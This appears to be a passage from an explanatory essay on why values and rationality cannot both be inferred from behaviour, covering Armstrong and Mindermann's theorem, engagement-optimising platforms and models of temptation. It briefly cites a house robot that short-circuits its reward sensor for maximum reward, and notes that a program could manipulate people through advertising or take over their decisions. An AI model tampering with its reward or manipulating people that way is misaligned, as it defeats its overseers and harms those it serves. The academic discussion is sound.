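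T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (V − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers the items she sees because she can't stop. She knows what to expect, so she visits only if S is at least zero. The table shows what happens as p rises, with V = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Average items viewed | Average value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
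| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

A platform that can measure only the middle column would see steady improvement until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves her with exactly zero value. They compare her departure to going "cold turkey" and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

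Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and the platform makes its content interesting for longer, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.89, she again views about 9 items but gets a value of 18 instead of 6. The platform cannot tell from session lengths alone which change it has made.

Often the same change does both. Suppose that as p rises from 0 toward 1, the average value of an item rises from 3 toward 4, because content that hooks people is also somewhat more enjoyable. The best setting for her is then about p = 0.55, where she views 6 items and gets 11.5, compared with 10 with no moreishness. The setting that maximizes her viewing is about p = 0.94, where she views nearly 20 items and gets nothing.

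Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can fail to be the most valuable for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep serving, and moreish content to potato chips.

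### Evidence from commitment and prediction

A platform needs evidence other than session length to find out which kind of content it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend. A user in the table with p = 0.8 wants to see 5 items and sees 9. The 4 unwanted items equal p/(1 − p), so the platform can recover p from her answer. The platform can also count visitors, since long sessions combined with fewer people choosing to visit suggest moreish content. It can also use satisfaction surveys, since p is larger than q if satisfaction falls as sessions get very long.

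Break reminders test more directly whether users want to stay on a platform. They give people who are only hooked a chance to leave, while people who are still interested will carry on. If many leave after a reminder, they were probably staying against their own wishes. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking how many users turn the reminders on voluntarily. If that number rises as the platform optimizes for engagement, the extra engagement is probably bad for users.

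Turning on a reminder is a form of commitment, and so is Peysakhovich's example of paying a personal trainer to get you out of bed at six in the morning. Like locking up savings in Laibson's model, paying the trainer is a sign of inner conflict, but it doesn't show that the client would otherwise have stayed in bed. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she may pay only to avoid the struggle of resisting temptation.

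A lack of demand for commitment is much weaker evidence that there is no conflict, because a naive person sees no need for commitment. An observer can detect naivety by comparing what a person expects to do with what she does. Suppose a gym charges 10 a visit or 60 for a monthly pass, and she buys the pass but goes four times, paying 15 a visit. She either expected to go more than six times or had another reason to want the pass. For example, she may have known that she would not go often, but bought the pass to make going easier, since each visit would then be free.

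To tell these explanations apart, the observer can ask her in advance how often she wants to go and how often she thinks she will. If she wants to go ten times, expects to go four and goes four, she has a self-control problem and knows it. If she wants and expects to go ten times but goes four, she has misjudged either her self-control or her free time. Her reasons for missing visits would help the observer determine which she misjudged.

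Experiments can also remove the temptation. As Kleinberg and colleagues report, Tromholt (2016) and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found that people induced to stay off social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people's long hours on social media show how much they value it. The evidence is not conclusive, because people can value things that don't make them happier, such as keeping up with the news.

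### Whose values count

An observer who understood both sides of the conflict perfectly would still not know which side to help. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, before any data arrive, that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Peysakhovich also chooses system 2 in advance, saying that his model gives a clear standard of welfare if we assume that system 2's utility is the true one.

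One reason to favor the planner's preferences is that people guard against their own temptations. They book the vegetarian restaurant and turn on the reminders, which suggests that they don't think the craving reflects what they value. The planner also takes more into account, including later consequences and the pleasure of the hamburger itself. Finally, the planner's preferences give an adviser one fixed standard, whereas someone using a hyperbolic model has to decide which day's preferences matter.

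The evidence from commitment is less one-sided than it looks, though, because the planner chooses first. The woman can restrict her lunch in the morning, but at lunchtime she can't undo that decision. If someone at the vegetarian restaurant offered to sell her a hamburger, she might well pay extra for it, and an observer could count that as evidence for her lunchtime preference.

She can also judge better at lunchtime how much she would enjoy a hamburger, since she wasn't hungry in the morning. An older approach, which Gul and Pesendorfer trace to Strotz in 1955, treats the morning woman and the lunchtime woman as separate selves with different preferences. On this view, a change is clearly an improvement only if it benefits every self. Removing an option can never qualify, because the self who wanted that option is worse off.

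Whether scrolling is bad for someone can depend on the same choice. In the table, the user with p = 0.8 views 4 items after she has had enough, and the model counts them as a loss of 4. Suppose each one also gives her a momentary pleasure worth 1.5 that the model leaves out. If this pleasure counts in full, the extra items are a net gain of 2, and the platform should keep her scrolling. Her viewing record doesn't show how much the pleasure should count. I think her wish to stop is a good reason to discount it heavily, but that is a judgment about her welfare, not a result of the model.

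In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, by contrast, a craving makes resisting unpleasant. When the woman with the strong craving has both meals in front of her, she gets 4 by giving in and only 2 by resisting. Eating the hamburger is then her best option, even though her commitment ranking puts it 6 below the vegetarian dish. An adviser who looked only at that ranking would urge her to resist, which would leave her worse off. It would be better to suggest a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers, where she could eat the vegetarian dish without the effort of resisting.

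Taking options away does not always work, however. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, give the example of an engineer whose manager blocks a shortcut so that he will test his work properly. He switches to another route that also skips the proper testing, and does the testing only after she adds an easier way to reach it.

The law sometimes avoids choosing between a person's conflicting wishes by relying on an outside standard. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, discuss fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who have a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward the people who depend on them. Under the "prudent investor rule", many US states judge a trustee's care by the principles of modern portfolio theory, so the trustee does not have to work out which of a beneficiary's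 moods reflects her real attitude to risk. Benthall and Shekman propose that designers of AI systems with fiduciary duties should likewise assess people's best interests before building the system. This is easier for managing a pension than for choosing lunch, because there is no comparable expert standard for how much weight to give a craving.

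## The theorem that values and rationality cannot both be read from behavior

Every method described so far needs some prior knowledge of how people go wrong. An observer could rank Alice's preferences only if he was confident that she was naive, and could infer the doctor's values only if he knew which odds she was using. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no record of behavior, however long, can by itself reveal both what a person values and how she falls short. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, doesn't solve the problem.

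### A perfect record

The theorem assumes an observer who already knows everything that behavior could reveal. He knows the smoker's whole policy, so he can predict what she would do in any situation, including those she will never meet. He knows how much she would smoke if cigarettes doubled in price and whether she would wear a nicotine patch. If speaking counts as an action, he also knows what she would answer if her doctor asked whether she wanted to quit.

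He therefore already has the evidence that helped in earlier sections, such as detours, commitments and choices made at different delays. He only has to choose one of the planner-reward pairs that would produce the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann call compatible pairs. For simplicity, they consider policies that specify one action in each situation and reward functions with values between −1 and 1. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so a policy can still depend on the past.

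### Any values fit any behavior

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

The second half of the theorem starts from the planner. If a planner can produce π at all, then by definition some reward function makes it do so. An observer can therefore keep any reward function by choosing a suitable planner, and can usually find a reward function that fits even after settling on a particular planner.

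A small example shows why observing her behavior doesn't help. Suppose the smoker makes a single choice between quitting and smoking, and has one of two reward functions, one favoring each option. A planner specifies what she does under each reward function, so there are four possible planners.

| Planner | If she values quitting | If she values smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Abstains | Smokes |
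| Perverse | Smokes | Abstains |
| Always smokes | Smokes | Smokes |
| Never smokes | Abstains | Abstains |

If she valued quitting, two of the four planners would make her smoke, and the same number would if she valued smoking. An observer who considered all four equally likely would therefore learn nothing about her values from seeing her smoke. The same is true of larger problems. If there are n possible policies, then for any reward function, exactly one in n planners turns it into the observed policy, so the observation is not evidence for one reward function over another.

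Suppose instead that the observer gives the rational planner a probability of 70 percent and each of the others 10 percent. Smoking then has a probability of 80 percent if she values smoking and 20 percent if she values quitting. If he started out undecided about her values, seeing her smoke makes him 80 percent sure that she values smoking. If he had given the 70 percent to the perverse planner, he would have become 80 percent sure that she values quitting. Her behavior is the same in both cases, so his conclusion comes entirely from what he assumed about planners.

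Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with a formula. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p). They compare this with Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

This ambiguity is much worse than the one that remains when the observer knows the planner. If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known discount factor, unlimited data determine their reward function up to reward shaping, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). When the planner is unknown, any plan could still be the best one, even with unlimited data.

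### A reward function that restates the habit

The extreme example from Rawat and Rust, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability, still fits when a person's actions affect their later choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose that the future is always worth 0. The score of each action is then log π(a | s), and the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 turns this back into π(a | s). In this model, the value of being in a situation is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. The exponentiated scores are the action probabilities, which sum to 1, so the value is log 1 = 0, as supposed.

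They also show that if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, this reward function differs from her true one only by shaping, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. For someone who smokes on nine evenings in ten, with each evening as a separate choice, it assigns smoking a reward 2.20 higher than abstaining. That is exactly how much she prefers smoking if her choices follow the Boltzmann rule, but if she smokes from weakness of will, it only measures how regular her habit is.

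### How much a helper could lose

A program meant to help the smoker has to act on some view of her values. To find out how badly the program could do, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies AI systems that receive faulty information about their rewards. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any error is possible, the robot can trust neither this reading nor a lower one from baking cakes. For an observer of human behavior, the unknown planner corresponds to the faulty sensor, because it stands between a person's values and the behavior the observer sees.

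The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Suppose the program chooses a course of action worth V according to R, when the best available course is worth M and the worst is worth m. If R is correct, the program's regret is M − V. If −R is correct, the best course is the one that R ranks last, so the program's regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the program does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible choice, no choice can guarantee less than half of the maximum regret.

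Suppose the program can lock up the smoker's cigarettes on any number of the next ten evenings, and each evening is worth 1 to her if she gets what she values and −1 if she doesn't.

| Evenings with cigarettes locked up | Regret if she values quitting | Regret if she values smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

The most cautious policy is to lock them up on half the evenings, which guarantees a regret of exactly 10. A program that acts on only one view of her values risks a regret of 20.

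The bound limits what a program can guarantee but doesn't predict how well it will do. If the program had good reason to be 99 percent sure that she values quitting, it could lock up the cigarettes every evening with an expected regret of only 0.2. But it cannot get such a reason from her policy alone.

Neither group of researchers finds the bound surprising. Everitt and colleagues point out that if every kind of error is possible, the observed rewards are effectively unconnected to the true ones. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, saw little novelty in this part of their work and urged them to emphasize their results about simplicity.

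### Four ways to read the smoker

The planner in the proof of the first theorem is absurd, since it would produce the same behavior whatever the person's values. The natural response is to reject it as contrived and look for the simplest planner and reward function that fit the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann test this response on three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function. The table applies each pair to the smoker and adds the reading most people would consider right.

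| Reading | What the planner does | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | How a program would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Produces her actual behavior, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Anything is equally good |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Let her carry on |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Stop her from doing whatever she is about to do |
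| Intended | Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | 0 | 1 | Help her quit |

All four planners return "smoke" when given the rewards in the same row. The degenerate pairs also account for the rest of her behavior. On the greedy reading, she gets a reward of 1 each for putting on a nicotine patch in the morning, telling her doctor that she longs to quit, and smoking on the way home. She has no inner conflict on this reading, because she is always doing exactly what she likes. On the anti-greedy reading, everything she does is a mistake, even when she ties her shoes.

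Her policy also covers what she would do after someone had manipulated her. Suppose an advertising campaign makes her smoke twice as much. Her behavior fits the explanation that the campaign changed her values and she is pursuing the new ones rationally, but it also fits the explanation that her values are the same and she has become worse at pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a program could show people manipulative advertisements and, when people bought the products, naively conclude that they really liked them. They propose that an action overrides a person's values when it puts her in a situation where her own policy has high regret. But regret depends on the reward function, so behavior alone cannot show whether anyone has manipulated her.

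A program with the intended reading of the smoker's behavior could still do harm. Left alone, she would smoke on all of the next ten evenings and score 0 out of a possible 10. A program designed only to raise this score would do best by taking control of her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework cannot represent self-determination, which is what most people would object to losing.

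### Measuring simplicity

To make "simplest" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it. In the usual version of Occam's razor based on this measure, each extra bit halves the initial probability of an explanation, so one that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely.

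We can follow the argument with invented lengths. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy has 1,000,000 bits.

1. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Anyone who has a program for the pair can add the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" and obtain a program for the policy. If that instruction takes 100 bits, every compatible pair must have at least 999,900 bits.
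2. The indifferent pair is hardly longer than the policy. Its planner consists of the program for the policy and the instruction "ignore the rewards and do this", and its reward function is "always 0". If these additions take 200 bits, the pair needs no more than 1,000,200 bits.
3. The indifferent pair is therefore within 300 bits of the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is.

The greedy pair needs similar additions. Its reward function returns 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. Its planner chooses the action with the highest reward, which takes only a loop and a comparison in most programming languages. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair.

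In the general version, Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if converting a compatible pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or into its own opposite, adds at most c bits. They prove that in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.

### The opposite reading

Any planner p has a negative, −p, which reverses the sign of a reward function before planning with it, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Given −R, this planner returns p(R), because the two reversals cancel. So if (p, R) fits the smoker's behavior, (−p, −R) fits it equally well, and in a c-reasonable language the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c bits.

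Applying this to the intended reading gives one in which the woman values smoking. Her mistakes are the patches and the promises to her doctor, and she gets what she wants only when she smokes her evening cigarette. This reading is less ridiculous than the degenerate ones, but it would lead a helpful program to do the wrong thing. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, describes a similar error. People who tried heroin would then act as though they wanted it, so a program might infer that everyone wants heroin and that avoiding it is a mistake.

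A small difference in length between the two readings is not evidence about what the smoker values, because which reading is shorter depends on the notation. Each extra bit halves a reading's probability, so if reversing the signs takes ten bits, the intended reading comes out about a thousand times more likely than its opposite. But many engineers describe problems in terms of losses to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. In a language designed for losses, a planner that seeks low numbers is shorter to write, so the opposite reading comes out more likely.

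### Counting running time as well

Program length may be the wrong measure. The greedy pair is short but slow, because its planner finds the action with the highest reward by checking every available action, and each check runs the whole policy again. If the smoker has 64 possible actions, the greedy pair takes about 64 times as long as the policy. A real brain has to decide quickly, so an observer might reasonably prefer explanations that are both short and fast.

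Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind, one that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length and one that adds the running time itself. The indifferent pair's planner does not use the rewards, so it runs about as fast as the policy, and a degenerate pair remains among the simplest under both measures.

The greedy pair does worse on these measures. Taking 64 times as long adds only 6 bits on the measure that uses the base-2 logarithm of running time, but on the other measure, the pair for a policy that takes 1,000 steps would take about 64,000. The penalty disappears if the planner can read the reward function's program instead of only using it to look up rewards, because it can then recognize a program of the form "1 if this is what the policy does" and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this result.

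They also consider limiting the complexity of just one component. But a limit on the reward function still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and a limit on the planner still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, the observer could use the indifferent reading for the smoker's mornings and the greedy reading for her evenings. The planner and reward function would then both be complex, but the result would still be useless to anyone who wanted to help her.

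### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended reading is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but none of these results shows that it is more complex at all. With the invented lengths above, it could also be about 1,000,000 bits long. If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favors the wrong readings; otherwise, the intended reading could be as simple as the degenerate ones or even slightly simpler.

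They begin by arguing that human error is complex. Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended reading has to include this general tendency, known as anchoring, but also specify how strong it is in each case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This shows that the intended reading is complex, but the policy is complex too, since it already specifies what each person would pay for chocolate after seeing any number. We need to know how much complexity the intended reading adds to the policy, and that depends on information the policy doesn't contain.

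Armstrong and Mindermann observe that any planner and reward function together determine how much a person loses by her mistakes in each situation. Under the indifferent and greedy readings, she always loses 0, and under the anti-greedy reading she loses 1 at every step. Under the intended reading, her losses vary from one situation to the next. The smoker may lose a great deal on an ordinary evening and nothing when she is choosing a coat. A program for the intended reading must therefore contain enough information to produce both her policy and these losses. If the losses add 10,000 bits of information beyond what is already in the policy, the intended reading has at least roughly 1,010,000 bits, and Occam's razor decisively rules it out.

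The conjecture therefore depends on whether a short program could work out the catalogue from the policy. One might, if the brain consisted of a set of goals and a separate, flawed planner. The shortest program for the smoker's behavior might then work by simulating those two parts, and reading off her mistakes would take few additional bits. Nobody knows what the shortest program looks like, but the models of temptation in the last section suggest that it would not separate goals from planning so neatly. A craving, a plan made that morning and a limited capacity for restraint can all affect what someone eats for lunch, and even a perfect simulation of all three would not show which of them represents that person's values.

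Disagreement about rationality is the most persuasive evidence that the catalogue requires extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky on a well-known gambling puzzle, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people with the same facts divide behavior into values and mistakes differently, then any division contains information about who made it. Answering a thousand independent yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake could take up to a thousand bits. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because people also disagree about questions that have simple answers.

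Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that extracts values from behavior. Revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, and it treats every failure as a choice. This lack of success is fairly weak evidence, because nobody has had a complete policy to test such a rule on, and physicists have also searched for centuries without finding a complete theory.

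The reviewer who saw little novelty in the regret bound also objected that this part of the draft relied on a strong, unjustified assumption about the complexity of the intended reading, and that the constant in the results might be so large that being "among the simplest" meant very little. After Armstrong and Mindermann replied, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The worry about the constant seems manageable, because the conversions are short in any ordinary programming language, and a few hundred bits is little compared with the complexity of a human being. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims without studying any human behavior. Experiments could not overturn the theorems, but experiments on how far people agree about mistakes would be relevant to the conjecture.

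### Does the programming language decide the answer?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their conclusion is false in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the intended reading and every other pair takes a very long program. Switching between two languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but the designer can make that amount as large as they like. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open question.

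The objection is correct, but it doesn't help the observer much, because he would already have to know the intended reading to design the special language. The information he hoped to get from the smoker's behavior would come from his choice of language instead.

In a less extreme version of the objection, the language has short words for craving, regret and giving in, so the intended reading is easy to express. People seem to think in something like this language, which may be why the intended reading seems so simple to us. But defining those words for a computer, in enough detail to apply them to every situation, would take a great deal of code. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about social skills, which feel simple to people but are very hard to program.

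### Does the argument prove too much?

A critic could argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would also discredit Occam's razor in physics, where it works well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. They could also construct a degenerate explanation, with empty starting conditions and one enormous law that lists everything that happens. If such explanations don't prevent physicists from finding the real laws, it is unclear why similar ones should prevent an observer from finding the smoker's real values.

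*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers a version of this objection with the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but nobody needs one, because an engineer would get the same predictions from either. Two interpretations of the smoker's behavior can also give the same predictions, yet one would lead a program to hide her cigarettes and the other to buy her more.

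The critic could correctly reply that physicists want to know more than what actually happened. They also want to know, for example, what would have happened to a bridge if the builders had used thinner steel. But the smoker's policy already includes what she would do in every hypothetical situation. All the compatible readings imply the same behavior in every one of these situations, yet they differ on whether she is better off with the cigarette. Physicists don't face any similar question once they can predict the outcome of every possible experiment.

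Still, simplicity does seem to help people work out each other's motives. Suppose the smoker tells her friends that she wants to quit but never wears a patch when she is alone. She may want to quit and have an unusual weakness that appears only in private, or she may just want her friends to think well of her. The second explanation is simpler, and most people would find it more likely. But both explanations already make sense to them, since each describes a woman who pursues familiar desires fairly competently. Nobody considers that she might have a basic desire to say the words "I want to quit". Simplicity can help people choose among a few sensible explanations, but the degenerate pairs show that it cannot narrow the possibilities to those few.

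### Does anyone infer values without assumptions?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning could reasonably complain that the theorem applies to a method nobody uses. Evans and colleagues assumed hyperbolic discounting, and Reddy and colleagues first watched people pursue known goals. Ordinary people also constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, often agree, and seem to do this well enough.

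Armstrong and Mindermann accept all of this. Their theorems apply to human observers too, so people who reach the same judgments must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that people who attribute preferences to someone may want to satisfy those preferences, not just predict what she will do. The simplest model for predicting her behavior may be useless for that.

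The theorem is still useful because it shows that training a system to predict people, even perfectly, is not enough for it to discover their values. In the study of pedestrians and drivers by Kim and colleagues, the most accurate predictor had no reward function. The theorem also matters when two observers agree about everything the smoker would do but disagree about what is good for her. Observing more of her behavior cannot settle their dispute, because they disagree about which of her actions are mistakes.

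Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer a person's values. They also claim that people do not learn these assumptions from observation. Children surely learn from adults which actions count as mistakes, but a child who hears her mother say "I shouldn't have smoked that" learns something about her mother's values only if she takes the remark as sincere. On the greedy reading, her mother says it simply because she enjoys saying it.

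## Assumptions and evidence that separate values from mistakes

An observer who wants to tell the smoker's values from her mistakes needs more than a record of her behavior. He can add an assumption about how people plan or what they could sensibly want. He can also look for other evidence, such as how she makes her choices, what she regrets, or how she responds to an experiment.

### Learning the planner from examples

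Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's planner instead of choosing one in advance. Their neural network takes a map of the situation and a reward function, and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network until its policies match the person's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This assumption alone doesn't avoid the theorem, because a woman who pursues her values and a woman with the opposite values who always works against them would still behave identically. They therefore tried two methods, each with a further assumption.

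In the known-rewards method, the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. He trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed while inferring her rewards in the others. Reddy and colleagues did much the same for false beliefs, but a network can represent many other kinds of mistake. In the near-optimal method, the observer knows none of her rewards but assumes that she plans fairly well. He trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner and uses it to make a first guess at her rewards. He then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behavior better.

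The test used simulated people on a grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The six types were perfect planners, naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, people who saw only nearby rewards, people who overestimated their moves' chance of success, and people who underestimated it. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward that an assistant would earn for the person by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. Separate averages for people with and without noise show where the gains came from.

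| Observer's approach | People without noise | People with noise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, near-optimal method | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, known-rewards method | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

Both learning methods did better overall than either fixed assumption, but much of the gain came from not having to know whether the person was noisy. An observer who did know could assume perfect planning for people without noise and Boltzmann errors for the rest, and would average 85.7 percent, almost as much as the near-optimal method. The known-rewards method had an advantage beyond this with noisy hyperbolic discounters, scoring about 99 percent, compared with 75 to 77 percent for the Boltzmann assumption. In a simulation, at least, an observer who knows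 what someone wants in a few thousand tasks can therefore learn how that person gives in to temptation in other tasks.

The network is also an imprecise planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for a person who planned perfectly rose from about 87 to 98 percent. They concluded that this imprecision hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

They also tried leaving out the near-optimal start, which allowed any combination of planner and rewards that fit the behavior. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, this method predicted 71 percent of a naive person's moves, compared with 62 percent for the near-optimal method. But an assistant that relied on the inferred rewards would have earned less than 3 percent of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this.

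Neither method would help much with a woman who smokes every evening. If she were a perfect planner, she would have to value smoking. That explanation fits her behavior, so an observer who starts by assuming that she plans almost optimally has no reason to drop that assumption.

For the known-rewards method, the observer needs tasks that resemble her evenings but in which he already knows what she wants. He may be sure that she wants to catch her train, but he can probably learn little about her cravings from her mistakes about trains. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people are likely to have different biases in different tasks. Her behavior around chocolate might be a better guide, but to use it he has to know how much she values resisting chocolate, so he makes a normative assumption when he counts this as a task with known rewards.

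### Allowing for consistent errors

The model Laidlaw and Dragan applied to the commuter's habit gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(βJ), where J is the policy's average total reward.

The policy model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The goal is clear, but players often repeat the same inefficient move. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted their moves no better than chance in any of the three kitchens tested. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other players, although its only human data were the current player's moves in a game of under three minutes.

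Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to infer rewards better too, but they leave that to later work. The example of the smoker shows why the model could help and why the inference is still difficult. Suppose an observer considers only two policies for her next ten evenings, smoking on all of them or on none, and each evening is worth 1 to her if she does what she values and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, she has a 27 percent chance of smoking every evening if she values quitting, and a 73 percent chance if she values smoking.

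If the observer starts 99 percent sure that she values quitting, one evening of smoking raises his belief that she values smoking from 1 to 2.7 percent. The other nine evenings change nothing, because he already expects them. Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the same ten evenings raised that belief to 99.6 percent.

However, with β = 1 the policy model makes it extremely unlikely that anyone would keep up a habit that leaves her worse off by 10 in total. A single evening of smoking then raises his probability to 99.6 percent. The benefit of the model depends on how bad a habit, judged by their own values, he thinks people can keep up, which is a large part of what he wanted to find out.

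*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation, so the smoker could choose coats reliably but cigarettes erratically. However, a lapse every night would be likely only if β were negative in the evenings, and to make it negative then, the observer would already have to know that she acts against her values in the evenings.

### Setting some choices aside

Some economists try to judge what is good for people without inferring a reward function. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Their criterion never ranks an available option above the one the person chose, and no other criterion with that property can rank more options.

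The criterion leaves some options unranked for someone whose choices reverse. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 can have $100 on one day or a different sum the day after. If the later sum is more than $200, she waits for it even when the $100 is available immediately. If it is $100 or less, she never waits. For anything in between, including the $110 from the earlier example, her choice depends on when she makes it, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other.

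The criterion doesn't help with the smoker either. If she smokes whenever she could abstain, it ranks smoking above abstaining, as revealed preference does. If she sometimes throws her cigarettes away in the morning and so chooses a smoke-free evening, it ranks neither option above the other. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim considers it an advantage that the approach needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. That is a fair point, but a friend must still decide whether to hide her cigarettes.

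Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion leaves some options unranked, and say that it allows for principled refinements. An obvious one is to discard choices made under conditions that make mistakes likely. Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008) summarizes a paper by Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian that lists such conditions, including complexity and passive choice, as when an employee stays with the default retirement plan.

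In those cases the observer can give a reason for discarding the choice that doesn't depend on what the person chose. She may never have looked at the other plans, or she may not have understood them. Temptation is harder because he can't work out from her choices which ones to discard. If he discards every choice made when the $100 is nine days away or less, on the grounds that the money is too tempting by then, she picks the $110 in all the choices that remain. If he instead discards every choice made earlier than that, on the grounds that she cannot yet feel how much she will want the money, she picks the $100.

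*A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people stop making mistakes about options once they have experienced them, and uses this to infer which preferences matter for welfare. That seems reasonable for a diner in a new city. The smoker has experienced thousands of cigarettes, so on this assumption her smoking probably reflects her values. But if she has never gone a month without a cigarette, the observer must decide whether she has experienced quitting, so the test still depends on the observer's judgment.

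### Bets that reveal a false belief

Kőszegi and Rabin start from choices where it is obvious what people want. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they describe a woman who has just seen a fair coin come up heads six times. A correct bet on tails wins her $1 with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins it with probability 0.55. She bets on tails, so she must think the probability of tails is above 0.55. After six tails, she favors heads just as strongly. She appears to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a side that hasn't come up for a while is due.

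Her mistake then helps the observer learn which berries she prefers. After six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. She chooses blueberries for the outcome she expects, so she must like them more. An observer who thought she knew the coin was fair would see no reason for her to prefer either arrangement.

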